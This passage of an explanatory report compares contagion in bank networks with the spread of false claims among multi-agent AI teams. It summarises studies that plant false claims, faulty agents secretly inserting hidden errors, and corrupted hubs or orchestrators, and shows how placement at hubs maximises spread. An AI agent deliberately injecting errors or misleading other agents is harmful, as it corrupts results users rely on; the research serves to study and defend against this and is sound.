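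A loss of 60 is larger than the four banks' combined equity of 40. In both connected networks, every bank defaults and the first bank's depositors lose the remaining 20. In the separate pairs, two banks survive because the loss cannot reach them, but the first bank's depositors lose 40. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise attribute the advantage of weakly connected networks to senior creditors, such as depositors, who bear more of a large loss and thereby protect the other banks.

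The change is especially abrupt in the complete network. A loss between 10 and 40 brings down only the first bank, but any larger loss brings down all four. Acemoglu and colleagues relate this to the view of Andrew Haldane, a former senior official at the Bank of England, that highly connected financial networks are "robust-yet-fragile".

Gai and Kapadia found a similar pattern in large random networks, even without changing the size of the shock. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) describes their model, in which each bank spreads its lending equally among its borrowers and recovers nothing from those that default. A bank with four borrowers and equity worth 20 per cent of its lending to other banks fails if one borrower defaults, because it loses 25 per cent of that lending. If it had six borrowers, it would lose about 17 per cent and survive.

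A bank is called vulnerable if one other bank's default can cause it to fail, and a large cascade requires many vulnerable banks to be linked together. When banks have very few connections, most are vulnerable, but the network consists of small separate groups, so failures stay local. With more connections, the vulnerable banks join up and large cascades become possible. If banks have too many connections, vulnerable banks become too rare to form a connected cluster. Just below that level of connection, large cascades are unlikely, but one that does occur affects almost the whole network.

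Real banking networks usually have a few highly connected banks, or hubs, and many banks with few connections. These models leave that feature out. Acemoglu and colleagues gave every bank the same total claims and debts to isolate the effect of the pattern of loans, and Gai and Kapadia's random networks contain no large hubs. Caccioli reports simulations in which networks with hubs withstood the failure of a randomly chosen bank better than Gai and Kapadia's networks did, but were more fragile when the most connected banks failed.

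### Default dominoes alone are rare

Visentin and colleagues cite studies that have used data from 13 countries to simulate what would happen if one bank defaulted on its debts to others. They also cite a 2011 review by Upper for the general finding that the chance of a domino effect is negligible, although the losses could be very large if one occurred.

One reason is that regulators advise banks to keep their largest loan to any single borrower well below their equity. Battiston and colleagues note that, as a result, one default almost never causes another in these simulations. In the three-bank example, B breaks this guideline badly by lending A six times its own equity. If B's loan had been smaller than its equity, A's default could not have brought B down by itself.

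Glasserman and Young calculated theoretical upper limits on the probability of contagion that hold for any pattern of loans. Caccioli and colleagues interpret this work as showing that, under Eisenberg and Noe's rule, contagion adds little to a bank's chance of default. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Glasserman and Young's model has no senior outside claims, which implicitly limits the size of the shocks. The model's results are therefore less reassuring about very large losses.

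Visentin and colleagues compared several models using the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union. When all the banks' outside assets lost 1 per cent of their value, Eisenberg and Noe's rule produced almost no further losses, even with balance sheets from the 2008 crisis. In the 2010 data, shocks below 1.5 per cent caused few defaults, so models in which only defaults spread losses produced almost no contagion. Between 1.5 and 3 per cent, the outcome depended heavily on whether certain well-connected banks failed. Above 3 per cent, most banks defaulted from the initial shock alone, leaving few for a cascade to reach.

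The evidence that one bank's default causes few others is fairly consistent, but it comes mostly from simulations that share similar assumptions. Loans between individual banks are often confidential, so Visentin and colleagues had to generate plausible networks from each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks. Real crises are hard to use as a test because governments have rescued large banks to prevent a cascade. Losses can also spread between banks without a default, so finding few defaults in these simulations does not mean that banks are safe from one another.

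### What gives a shock more force

During the 2007–2008 crisis, banks lost more from expecting their counterparties to default than from actual defaults. According to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, about two-thirds of the losses from counterparty risk came from falling valuations and the rest from defaults. Britain's Financial Services Authority put the share from falling valuations at four-fifths.

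These figures support DebtRank's central idea but do not confirm its exact formula. Many of the revaluations concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Visentin and colleagues apply DebtRank to ordinary loans between banks, but acknowledge that banks do not revalue those loans in the same way.

Simulations with DebtRank produce much larger losses than simulations based on defaults. Bardoscia and colleagues applied their 2015 version to 183 listed European banks and cut the value of every bank's outside assets by 0.5 per cent. Contagion multiplied the initial losses by about three in normal periods and by six during the crisis. They too reconstructed their networks from totals. The size of the effect also depends on the assumption that loans lose value in proportion to the borrower's loss of equity.

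Banks can also harm each other without any contract between them. If many banks hold the same asset and its price falls, they all lose money at once, which is a common-mode failure. It can turn into a cascade if some of them respond by selling, in what economists call a fire sale. Their sales push the price down further, which causes new losses for other holders and may force them to sell as well.

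Borrowing makes the necessary sales much larger than the loss that prompts them. A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 10 has assets worth ten times its equity. If it loses 2 per cent of its assets, it has assets of 98 and equity of 8. To return to a ratio of ten, it must reduce its assets to 80 by selling 18, almost a fifth of what it holds, and using the money to repay debt.

Selling assets early to reduce risk makes sense for one bank, but it can be dangerous when many do it together. Caccioli describes a model in which banks that did this made the system less stable than banks that did nothing until they failed. The more aggressively the banks tried to restore their original ratio, the less stable the system became.

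Shared holdings can connect banks that appear unrelated. Cont and Schaanning studied 51 European banks and found that many pairs had no holdings in common, but every pair was linked indirectly through other banks' holdings. Sales by one bank in a pair could therefore eventually reduce the value of the other's assets.

The banks that matter most can also change during a crisis. *Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* examines the largest institutional holders of government debt from Greece, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and Spain during the crisis of 2010–2012. The model's estimates suggest that the system was mostly stable before the crisis and became unstable during it. In the simulations, the biggest holders were usually the most important, but some smaller holders could also cause serious damage once the system was unstable. These results don't show how well such models predict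 actual bank failures.

Loans between banks and shared holdings can be much more dangerous together than apart. Caccioli and others simulated contagion in the Austrian banking network through loans alone, shared holdings alone, and both. When banks' outside assets were sufficiently correlated, neither route caused large cascades by itself, but the two together could destabilise the system. A fire sale reduces the equity that banks need to absorb a default, and each default leads to more sales.

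The Austrian study had to assume how closely the banks' outside assets were correlated. Poledna and colleagues had data on both the loans and the holdings of Mexican banks, and they too found that ignoring how the two interact led to a significant underestimate of total losses.

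## How does an error spread from one AI agent to others?

How far an error spreads depends on which agents send messages to which others and on how often agents accept false claims. An agent can reject or correct a false claim it receives, whereas a bank that has lent money to a failed borrower has to bear its share of the loss.

### How a false claim becomes a premise

An agent's model works from text called its context, which includes the agent's instructions, its earlier results and messages from other agents. The model can therefore build on a false claim in a message as it would on any other information.

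Suppose the shop's five agents work as a mesh, and the forecaster wrongly predicts sales of 500 umbrellas. The planner reads this and writes a plan for 500 umbrellas. In the next round, the forecaster reads the plan, which appears to confirm the forecast even though its number came from there. A buyer that reads both messages appears to have two sources for the figure of 500, but both come from the same mistake.

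*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent adopts a false claim when its output relies on the claim. The output may state the claim as fact, or it may contain a conclusion or action that would not hold without it. If the checker writes that the forecaster predicts 500 umbrellas but that the shop has never sold more than 50, it has not adopted the forecast. If the buyer orders 500 umbrellas, it has adopted the forecast even if it never mentions it. Searching the messages for the false forecast would therefore wrongly count the checker and miss the buyer.

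A single message can make an agent give up a correct answer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the evidence it needed for a task, then compared its answers with and without a message from another agent. They tested five models, including gpt-4o-mini and kimi-k2.6, on writing database queries, reading comprehension and questions that draw on several documents. The models answered 2,667 items correctly without the message, but got 297 of these (11 per cent) wrong with it. In the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32 per cent.

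The receivers mostly copied the sender's mistake. In 77 of the 82 cases that Gong and colleagues checked by hand or by audit, the receiver's new answer matched the specific wrong answer in the message. When they rewrote a correct message so that it reached a wrong conclusion, accuracy fell in all 11 combinations they tried. Labelling the message as unverified or telling the receiver to put its own evidence first made no clear difference, and letting the receiver answer before it saw the message did not help.

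Correct messages often lead a receiver to the right answer when it would otherwise be wrong, so ignoring all messages would not solve the problem. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

Some agents may be much harder to mislead. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that nine models adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3 per cent of the time. But a single instruction to trust the claim without checking it removed this resistance, which suggests that acceptance depends partly on the instructions developers write, not only on the model. The two studies used different tasks and ways of counting, so their rates are not directly comparable.

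### A model of adoption and correction

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of a false claim with two numbers. The adoption chance β is the probability that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim leads the receiver to adopt it too. The correction rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim from one round to the next. A table A records the connections, with aᵢⱼ equal to 1 if agent i receives messages from agent j and 0 if it does not. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then:

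sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [ 1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)) ]

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and has not corrected it, and the second covers an agent that did not hold it. The product Πⱼ is the probability that none of the agent's senders convinces it, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does.

When the error is new, every s is close to zero. This makes 1 − sᵢ close to 1, and the chance that at least one sender succeeds is close to the sum of the separate chances. The equation becomes:

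sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Over repeated rounds, the largest possible growth factor is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the table of connections. An error can keep growing if this factor is above one, which is the same as saying:

βρ(A) > δ

With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, an error dies out in a two-way star of five agents. The hub can send the error to four workers, but each worker can only send it back to the hub. That gives four round trips of two steps each, so the spectral radius ρ(A) is √4 = 2, and βρ(A) is 0.4, which is below δ. In a full mesh of five, each agent sends to four others, so ρ(A) is 4 and βρ(A) is 0.8. This exceeds δ by 0.3, so the error grows by about 30 per cent per round at first.

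A growing error can level off before every agent holds it. With these values, the full equation gives an average of 1.3 adopting agents in the mesh after one round, and the average levels off at about 1.6 out of five, because an agent that already holds the claim can't adopt it again and half of those that hold it correct it each round. An error that dies out can still do harm first. If it starts at the hub of the star, the average number of adopting agents in the star also reaches 1.3 after one round, and doesn't fall to about 0.6 until round five.

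The condition is least useful for a one-way chain. An error in such a chain can never return to an agent that has already passed it on, so the spectral radius is zero and the condition is not met, whatever the value of β. But if each of the four handoffs in a chain of five agents succeeds with probability 0.9, the error reaches the last agent 66 per cent of the time. The loans between banks A, B and C also formed no loop but could still pass on large losses. The spectral radius shows whether an error can sustain itself by circulating, but when a team of agents runs once and places an order, an error can do damage in a single pass.

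### Tests on real agents

Xie and colleagues tested whether the equation fits real message traffic by giving one of five agents a random codeword and recording which agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each topology and chose the values of β and δ that best matched the results.

| | One-way chain | Two-way star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius ρ(A) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
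| Fitted β | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Fitted δ | 0.005 | 0 | 0.025 |
| βρ(A) | 0 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| Share of agents reached | 92% | 100% | 98% |

The condition does not account for the spread in the chain, where βρ(A) is zero but the codeword still reached 92 per cent of the agents. The equation does fit the chain well, because it models the codeword passing from one agent to the next and does not rely on the spectral radius, ρ(A).

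However, these near-zero values of δ are weak evidence about whether agents correct errors, because a random codeword is neither true nor false and an agent has no reason to correct it. The test also counts literal repetition rather than adoption.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions. They tested this in six widely used frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents, arranged in a chain in LangChain and MetaGPT, a star in LangGraph and CrewAI, and a mesh in AutoGen and CAMEL.

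The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and an average of 89 per cent of agents in the sixth, LangChain. In chains, it spread one step at a time. In stars, it spread to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in meshes it reached every agent within three steps. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the spread.

This result probably overstates the danger from an ordinary mistake, because an agent has more reason to trust its standing instructions than a message from another agent. In separate tests on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message. Although the claim reached the final result 47 per cent of the time in one combination of framework and task, it usually failed to do so, which fits the low adoption rates in *The Self-Correction Illusion*.

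More persuasive versions of the claims succeeded far more often. When Xie and colleagues fitted their equation to those runs, δ was between 0 and 0.02, and a smaller set of fits gave 0.08 for LangGraph and 0.10 for AutoGen. The agents in these runs had false claims to correct, so these figures are better evidence that they rarely corrected them. But the claims were designed to be believed. Xie and colleagues also do not name the model that ran the agents, so it is hard to know whether other models would do better.

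The outcome depended on more than topology. The LangGraph and CrewAI teams were both stars, but the persuasive claims corrupted almost every final result in LangGraph and only 42 per cent in CrewAI. Errors planted in a hub also spread much further than errors planted in a worker.

A single β for the whole team also hides differences between its members. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured each agent separately. They ran the same question-answering task with and without a planted error, and another model scored how much each agent's input and output changed between runs. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on different kinds of error, such as false statements and irrelevant material. They then multiplied the estimates along every path through the workflow and added up the results. Because this method counts paths and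 not just loops, it also works for a one-way chain.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models in six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a mesh. Its ranking of how badly an error would affect the final output had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the effect directly. This is good evidence that the behaviour of single agents can explain much of what happens to the team. However, the method only ranks how much the output changes and does not predict how often the final answer will be wrong.

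### Why late correction costs more

If someone spots the umbrella mistake before the planner reads the forecast, only one number has to change. Once the planner and the buyer have acted on the wrong number, the plan and the orders are wrong too. If only the forecast is then corrected, an agent reading all three messages will see 50 in one and 500 in the other two.

Xie and colleagues call this growing resistance to correction "consensus inertia". When they intervened at step two, four or six of a workflow, the false claim had already affected an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work, respectively. Some of this increase comes from waiting longer, and the figures measure how much work needs repair, not whether late corrections fail more often.

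Errors that nobody planted also tend to surface late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and an agent then acted on it. In one subset of the runs, the median delay was five steps for fabricated facts and 8.5 for misread observations.

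The information needed to correct an error was often available. In 90 per cent of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence contradicting the error, but the agents never used it. Because the study covers only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents caught similar errors in time.

### How many connections are safe?

Messages carry corrections as well as mistakes, so cutting connections to stop an error can also block its correction. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapted a model of epidemics to study this trade-off. In their model, an agent either has not received the false claim, has received it but not passed it on, is spreading it, or has rejected it. An agent that has rejected the claim can later lose the correction and become open to the claim again.

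In the simplest version of their model, an error can start to multiply when:

qτρ(A) > 1

Here q is the probability that an agent exposed to the claim adopts it, and τ is the average number of times an agent that has adopted the claim exposes each neighbour to it before being corrected. The condition closely resembles βρ(A) > δ, but it separates rejecting a claim on arrival, which lowers q, from correcting it after adoption, which lowers τ.

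Niu and colleagues combine this upper limit on connections with a lower one. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65 per cent of the time on its own, and takes a majority vote of its answer and its neighbours' answers. To be right 90 per cent of the time, it needs at least 16 neighbours. With τ at 0.12, the safe range depends on how easily agents adopt errors:

| Chance of adoption per exposure (q) | Numbers of neighbours that are both accurate and safe |
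|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | None |

The lower limit assumes that agents make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, asking more neighbours improves accuracy less, and the safe range may shrink or disappear.

The upper limit assumes that each new connection adds exposure. If a sender has a fixed amount of communication to share among its recipients, more recipients mean less exposure for each one. Niu and colleagues prove that, in this case, the number of connections doesn't affect whether an error starts to multiply if all agents are equally easy to convince. The number of connections can still affect how far a particular error travels.

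Each message may also have less effect when an agent receives many. In the codeword test, the fitted β was 0.92 in the chain, where each agent had at most one sender, and 0.37 in the mesh, where each had four. If all four senders in the mesh repeated the codeword, the chance of the agent passing it on would be 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84 per cent, close to the chain's 92 per cent. However, the test was not designed to measure how the number of senders affects β.

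Niu and colleagues also used 36 invented tasks to test six agents built on the model grok-4.3. They gave one agent a false answer and counted how many of its immediate neighbours adopted it.

| Neighbours per agent | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of neighbours that adopted the error | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

More connections spread the error by exposing more agents, without making any of them easier to convince. But the design largely fixed the one-third rate, because two of the six private sources had reliability scores below the false message's 0.80. Each agent saw its own source's score and the false message's score, and agents followed the higher one in all 420 decisions. The experiment confirms that exposure adds up as the model assumes, but it provides little evidence about how readily agents accept errors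 without such scores.

In 12 of the tasks, Niu and colleagues let the error spread until it stopped. It reached 20 per cent of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33 per cent when each had four. Giving each agent a fifth neighbour, which connected every agent to every other, did not increase the final spread.

### Hallucinations can shrink or grow

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or lacks support. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed hallucinations through 500 chains of two or three agents, which wrote about ten topics such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and each could read everything the earlier agents had written.

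In the chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Tracking individual claims from one agent to the next helps explain both changes. The later agent corrected 35 per cent of claims and weakened another 19 per cent. It left 21 per cent as uncorrected hallucinations and worsened another 7 per cent. It also deleted 11 per cent, and spoiled or needlessly removed a further 4 per cent, which had been factual.

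The fall in hallucinations may be due as much to the choice of models as to revision. In the main experiment, the average scores for each model match the scores for each position, with GPT-5.3 first and LLaMA last. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with LLaMA had the lowest final scores (0.26 and 0.27) and those that ended with GPT-5.3 had the highest (0.33 and 0.34). They report that later rewriting increased hallucination in one order that began with LLaMA. They also describe tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but give no results for them.

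*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) examines how planted errors affect a group of agents. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 questions from two factual tests, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and exchanged answers for five rounds. Without interference, the final hallucination rate was 0.94 times the initial one. When one agent injected false claims, the final rate was 1.28 times the initial one.

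Longer discussions and larger groups made the problem worse. The rate rose from 8.2 per cent after one round to 16.1 per cent after ten, and from 9.4 per cent with three agents to 15.7 per cent with twelve. These measurements support the idea that repeated exchange can amplify an error, but the exact figures are doubtful because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The round-by-round figures for the planted errors rise from 0.082 to 0.146, a factor of about 1.78, not 1.28.

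The two studies suggest that agents often reduce each other's ordinary hallucinations but have more trouble correcting false claims that someone keeps repeating. The comparison is loose, since one study used short chains of revisions and the other used repeated discussion.

### Do stronger models correct more errors?

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so there are fewer to spread. Gong and colleagues compared four sending models whose accuracy ranged from 37 to 85 per cent. The more accurate senders overrode fewer correct answers, but their mistakes could still override correct ones.

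The choice of reviewing model can matter a great deal. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes one model revising another's answers. When the two models swapped roles, the new reviser corrected 263 wrong answers and spoiled 10 correct ones, raising accuracy from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent. These figures imply that there were 500 questions, and that the reviser fixed about 80 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled about 6 per cent of the right ones. The study's main comparisons used older open-weight models from the Llama 3.2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families.

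Jamshidi also compared teams in which all six agents ran on the same model. Hallucinations grew in all three teams, by a factor of 1.20 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.28 with Qwen3.8-Max and 1.49 with GPT-5.3. The models that were more accurate in the study amplified errors less, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues the opposite. Larger models tend to give more definite answers and to agree more given similar evidence, so a shared mistake may be harder to correct in a group of them. This is plausible for errors that have already spread widely, but it is an argument about group behaviour, not a measurement of correction rates. Settling the question would require measuring β and δ in the same team on the same tasks while changing only the model's strength.

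## What happens when a central AI agent is corrupted?

If the shop's planner is the hub of a star network, a corrupted planner can mislead the other four agents directly. A corrupted forecaster can mislead them only if the planner accepts its figures and passes them on. Experiments confirm that corruption at the centre does more harm, but in some of them the central agent also protected its team by catching the other agents' mistakes.

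### The same error at the hub and at a worker

Xie and colleagues compared the hub and worker positions in CrewAI and LangGraph, the star-shaped frameworks from their earlier tests. Each team had a hub and three workers.

| Share of agents that adopted the error | Planted at the hub | Planted at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

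If harm means the number of agents that adopt an error, both hubs are clearly keystones.

The worker figures are surprisingly low. If the corrupted worker always used the error and nobody else did, the share would be 25 per cent, because one worker is a quarter of the team. So in many runs, even the corrupted worker probably did not use the error. One possible reason is that a LangGraph worker acts only when the hub selects it, so a corrupted worker may have had little chance to act.

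Position alone does not explain the gap. Xie and colleagues' equation assumes that a claim is equally likely to be adopted whichever agent sends or receives it, and with the values they fitted to a star network, an error at a worker would also soon reach every agent. The hubs must therefore have adopted workers' claims much less readily than workers adopted the hubs' claims, probably because a worker receives the hub's message as an instruction to follow, while the hub receives the worker's message as a result to assess.

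Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found signs of the same effect in teams not arranged as stars. They rewrote one agent's instructions to make it slip hidden errors into its work, then gave the team programming problems. In Camel, a team of two, accuracy was 25.3 per cent when the agent giving the instructions was faulty and 29.3 per cent when the agent writing the code was. In MetaGPT, a chain of five, it was 22.0 per cent with a faulty product manager and 26.8 per cent with a faulty programmer. The differences are only seven or eight problems out of 164, but both are in the same direction. Huang and colleagues suggest that Camel's programmer struggled to recognise harmful instructions because its role was simply to follow them.

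Teams of agents that debate a question before answering it have the same weakness. An agent called the orchestrator runs the debate. *MADBench* (2026), a security test for such teams, reports that a corrupted orchestrator can easily make the debate depart from its normal behaviour.

### Overturning a convention from the hubs

Larger networks can have many hubs, and one hub alone may not be able to mislead everyone. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measures how many agents it takes to change the behaviour of a population of 10,000, and whether their position in the network matters.

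The agents played the naming game. Two neighbouring agents each choose one of two words, such as "young" or "old", and both gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. Nothing rewards the population for agreeing as a whole, but it usually settles on one word.

Passaro and colleagues reused policies that an earlier study had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, because running a language model for every choice would have taken too much computation. That study had described each possible memory to each model and recorded how likely the model was to choose each word. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in a table of the recorded probabilities and picks a word accordingly.

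At the start of each test, the whole population agreed on one word. The researchers then made some members committed agents, which always promoted the other word. They searched for the critical share, the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in at least half of 200 runs.

The researchers used two networks with different numbers of hubs. In the uneven one, half the agents had four or five neighbours, and the best-connected 2.5 per cent had between 36 and 100. In the more even one, about 84 per cent had four or five neighbours. The researchers tested 11 pairs of words in both directions for each model.

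| Critical share of committed agents | Placed at hubs | Placed at random | Placed at low-degree positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven network, median | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Uneven network, mean | 9.0% | 21.1% | 36.6% |
| More even network, median | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| More even network, mean | 14.5% | 19.0% | 21.3% |

In the typical case on the uneven network, 260 committed agents at the hubs could have the same effect as 1,600 at random positions or 3,490 at the periphery. The gap was much smaller on the more even network, where the best-connected agents stood out less.

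Hubs have this power in the simulation largely because they take part in more conversations. At each step, the program picks a link at random and the two agents on it interact, so an agent with ten times as many links has ten times as many conversations. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents average 54.8 links, compared with 8.6 for the whole network, so they fill about 16 per cent of the places in conversations. A random 16 per cent of agents fills the same share, and the least-connected 34.9 per cent, with four or five links each, fill between 16 and 18 per cent.

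The three critical shares on the uneven network are almost equal when measured in conversations. The match may be partly luck, because each median combines results from four models and many word pairs. But it suggests that a well-connected agent would have much less influence than its number of links implies if it rarely sent messages.

Results also varied widely between words, which the medians don't show. For three word pairs, agents based on QwQ-32B preferred one word so strongly that switching the population to the other required committing nearly 98 per cent of agents to it, even when the hubs were committed first. For two of those pairs, committing about 0.1 per cent of agents, at the hubs, was enough to switch the population in the opposite direction. A model's preference between two options can therefore matter more than the network.

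Llama was the main exception. Each pair has a weaker word, which a fully connected population tends not to choose. In six of the nine Llama pairs that could be compared, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn agreement on the weaker word wherever they were placed. The search could not reliably distinguish between such small numbers, so the effect of placement was not statistically significant, although the order was still as expected. In two other pairs, agreement on one of the words collapsed without any committed agents.

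Whether sparse connections made a population easier or harder to overturn also depended on the model, when the committed agents were placed at random and only the shape of the network changed. Committed agents had to make up 28.8 per cent of a fully connected population to overturn the word that Phi-4 agents preferred, but only 12.8 per cent when every agent had four neighbours. For Llama, the share needed rose from 23.7 to 30.7 per cent.

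All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the task is very simple, with two words and a memory of five interactions. The naming game also has no correct answer, so an agent has no evidence for rejecting the rival word, whereas the checker in the shop can compare a forecast with past sales. The critical shares are therefore better evidence of how agents keep or abandon a shared habit than of how easily a few agents could spread a factual error.

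### How a hub catches workers' mistakes

Huang and colleagues' main experiment points to an advantage of having a central agent. They tested six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, each with one faulty agent, on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging text quality. Average performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, which have an agent above the others, by 10.5 per cent in flat teams, whose members all exchange messages, and by 23.7 per cent in chains.

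The faulty agents in this experiment were workers, such as a programmer or a debater. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did well because the agent at the top received several versions of the answer and could notice when one was wrong. The smaller test, in which the agents giving instructions were faulty, is therefore a better guide to what happens when the leader is faulty.

The ranking is less certain than it appears, because there were only two systems of each type, and the systems also differed in size and instructions. One of the flat systems had only two agents. In some tasks, planted errors improved the results of both hierarchical systems, which reduced their average loss. An obvious mistake can prompt the other agents to recheck the work and find mistakes that were already there.

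Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a larger and better controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In the independent teams, agents worked alone and the software simply joined their answers.

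| | Single agent | Independent | Mesh | Star | Star with some messages between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Failure rate relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The top row shows error amplification, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra work that failures of coordination cause and estimate from the text that the agents produce. The 17.2 does not mean that a team failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the tasks. When Kim and colleagues compare failure rates instead, they get an amplification of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The bottom row, calculated from the average completion rates, shows similarly small differences. Once they accounted for other features of the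 teams, error amplification had no significant effect on success (p = 0.66).

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of why a checking hub might help. Suppose n agents each make an error with probability p, and one error is enough to spoil the result. If nobody checks their work, the chance of failure is at most np. A hub that catches a share d of the errors lowers this limit to np(1 − d). The paper compares its model with Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4. Their ratio would mean that the hub caught about 74 per cent of errors, but the figures measure extra work rather than failures, so they cannot establish this.

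The kinds of mistake that Kim and colleagues found are better evidence of filtering. Agents forgot or left out necessary information in 24.1 per cent of cases in independent teams, 11.2 per cent in meshes and 8.3 per cent in stars. Contradictions occurred in 16.8, 11.5 and 9.1 per cent. A hub therefore seems to catch somewhat more of these mistakes than agents checking each other. But meshes achieved most of the same improvement over independent teams, and they completed slightly more tasks overall than stars.

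On a web-research task, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in the same star network. For all three companies' models, teams with strong workers and a weak hub did better than teams with weak workers and a strong hub. However, a weak hub's mistakes are unintentional, and it may still pass on good work, so this result does not show how a team would cope with a hub that keeps promoting a false claim.

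Newer evidence goes against the idea that hierarchies are generally more robust. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. When they corrupted the message carrying evidence to the agent that made the final check or decision, flat teams succeeded 41 to 42 percentage points more often than chains or hierarchies. When they disrupted earlier messages, the structures performed almost equally well.

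Zhou and colleagues attribute the flat teams' advantage mainly to a second route for the correct evidence to arrive. A central agent is a poor filter if it has only one source and no way to check it. This may also explain why the study's results differ from those of Huang and colleagues, whose top-level agents could compare several answers to the same question.

A filter can also deteriorate without an attack. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compared records of failures in teams with different topologies and found that each topology had characteristic problems. In centralised teams, the hub's standard for checking results drifted out of line with what its workers were doing.

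### When is a star safer than a mesh?

In a star network, the hub can stop a worker's error before it reaches the other workers, but no other agent can intercept the hub's own errors on their way to the workers. Which topology is safer therefore depends on how often the hub is the corrupted agent. An equation from the study of human opinions can be used to estimate the balance between these two effects.

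Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that this equation, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, closely matched how language-model agents changed their minds in stars and fully connected networks:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) [ αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t) ]

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's confidence in the false answer in round t, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is its initial confidence. Its stubbornness γᵢ is how strongly it holds to that initial view. The weight αᵢ is how much it relies on its latest view instead of on its neighbours, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its trust it gives to agent j.

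In an example with five agents, one is corrupted, and its confidence in the false answer stays at 1. The honest agents start with a confidence of 0, have a stubbornness of 0.2 and an α of 0, and trust every agent they hear from equally.

In a mesh, each honest agent hears from the corrupted agent and three honest ones, so its confidence b settles at 0.5, the solution to b = 0.8 × (1 + 3b)/4. In a star with a corrupted hub, the workers hear only from the hub, and their confidence settles at 0.8. If a worker is corrupted instead, the hub hears from that worker and three honest ones. The hub's confidence then settles at 0.38 and the honest workers' at 0.31.

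| Corrupted agent | Average confidence of the four honest agents in the false answer |
|---|---|
| Any agent in the mesh | 0.500 |
| The hub of the star | 0.800 |
| A worker in the star | 0.327 |

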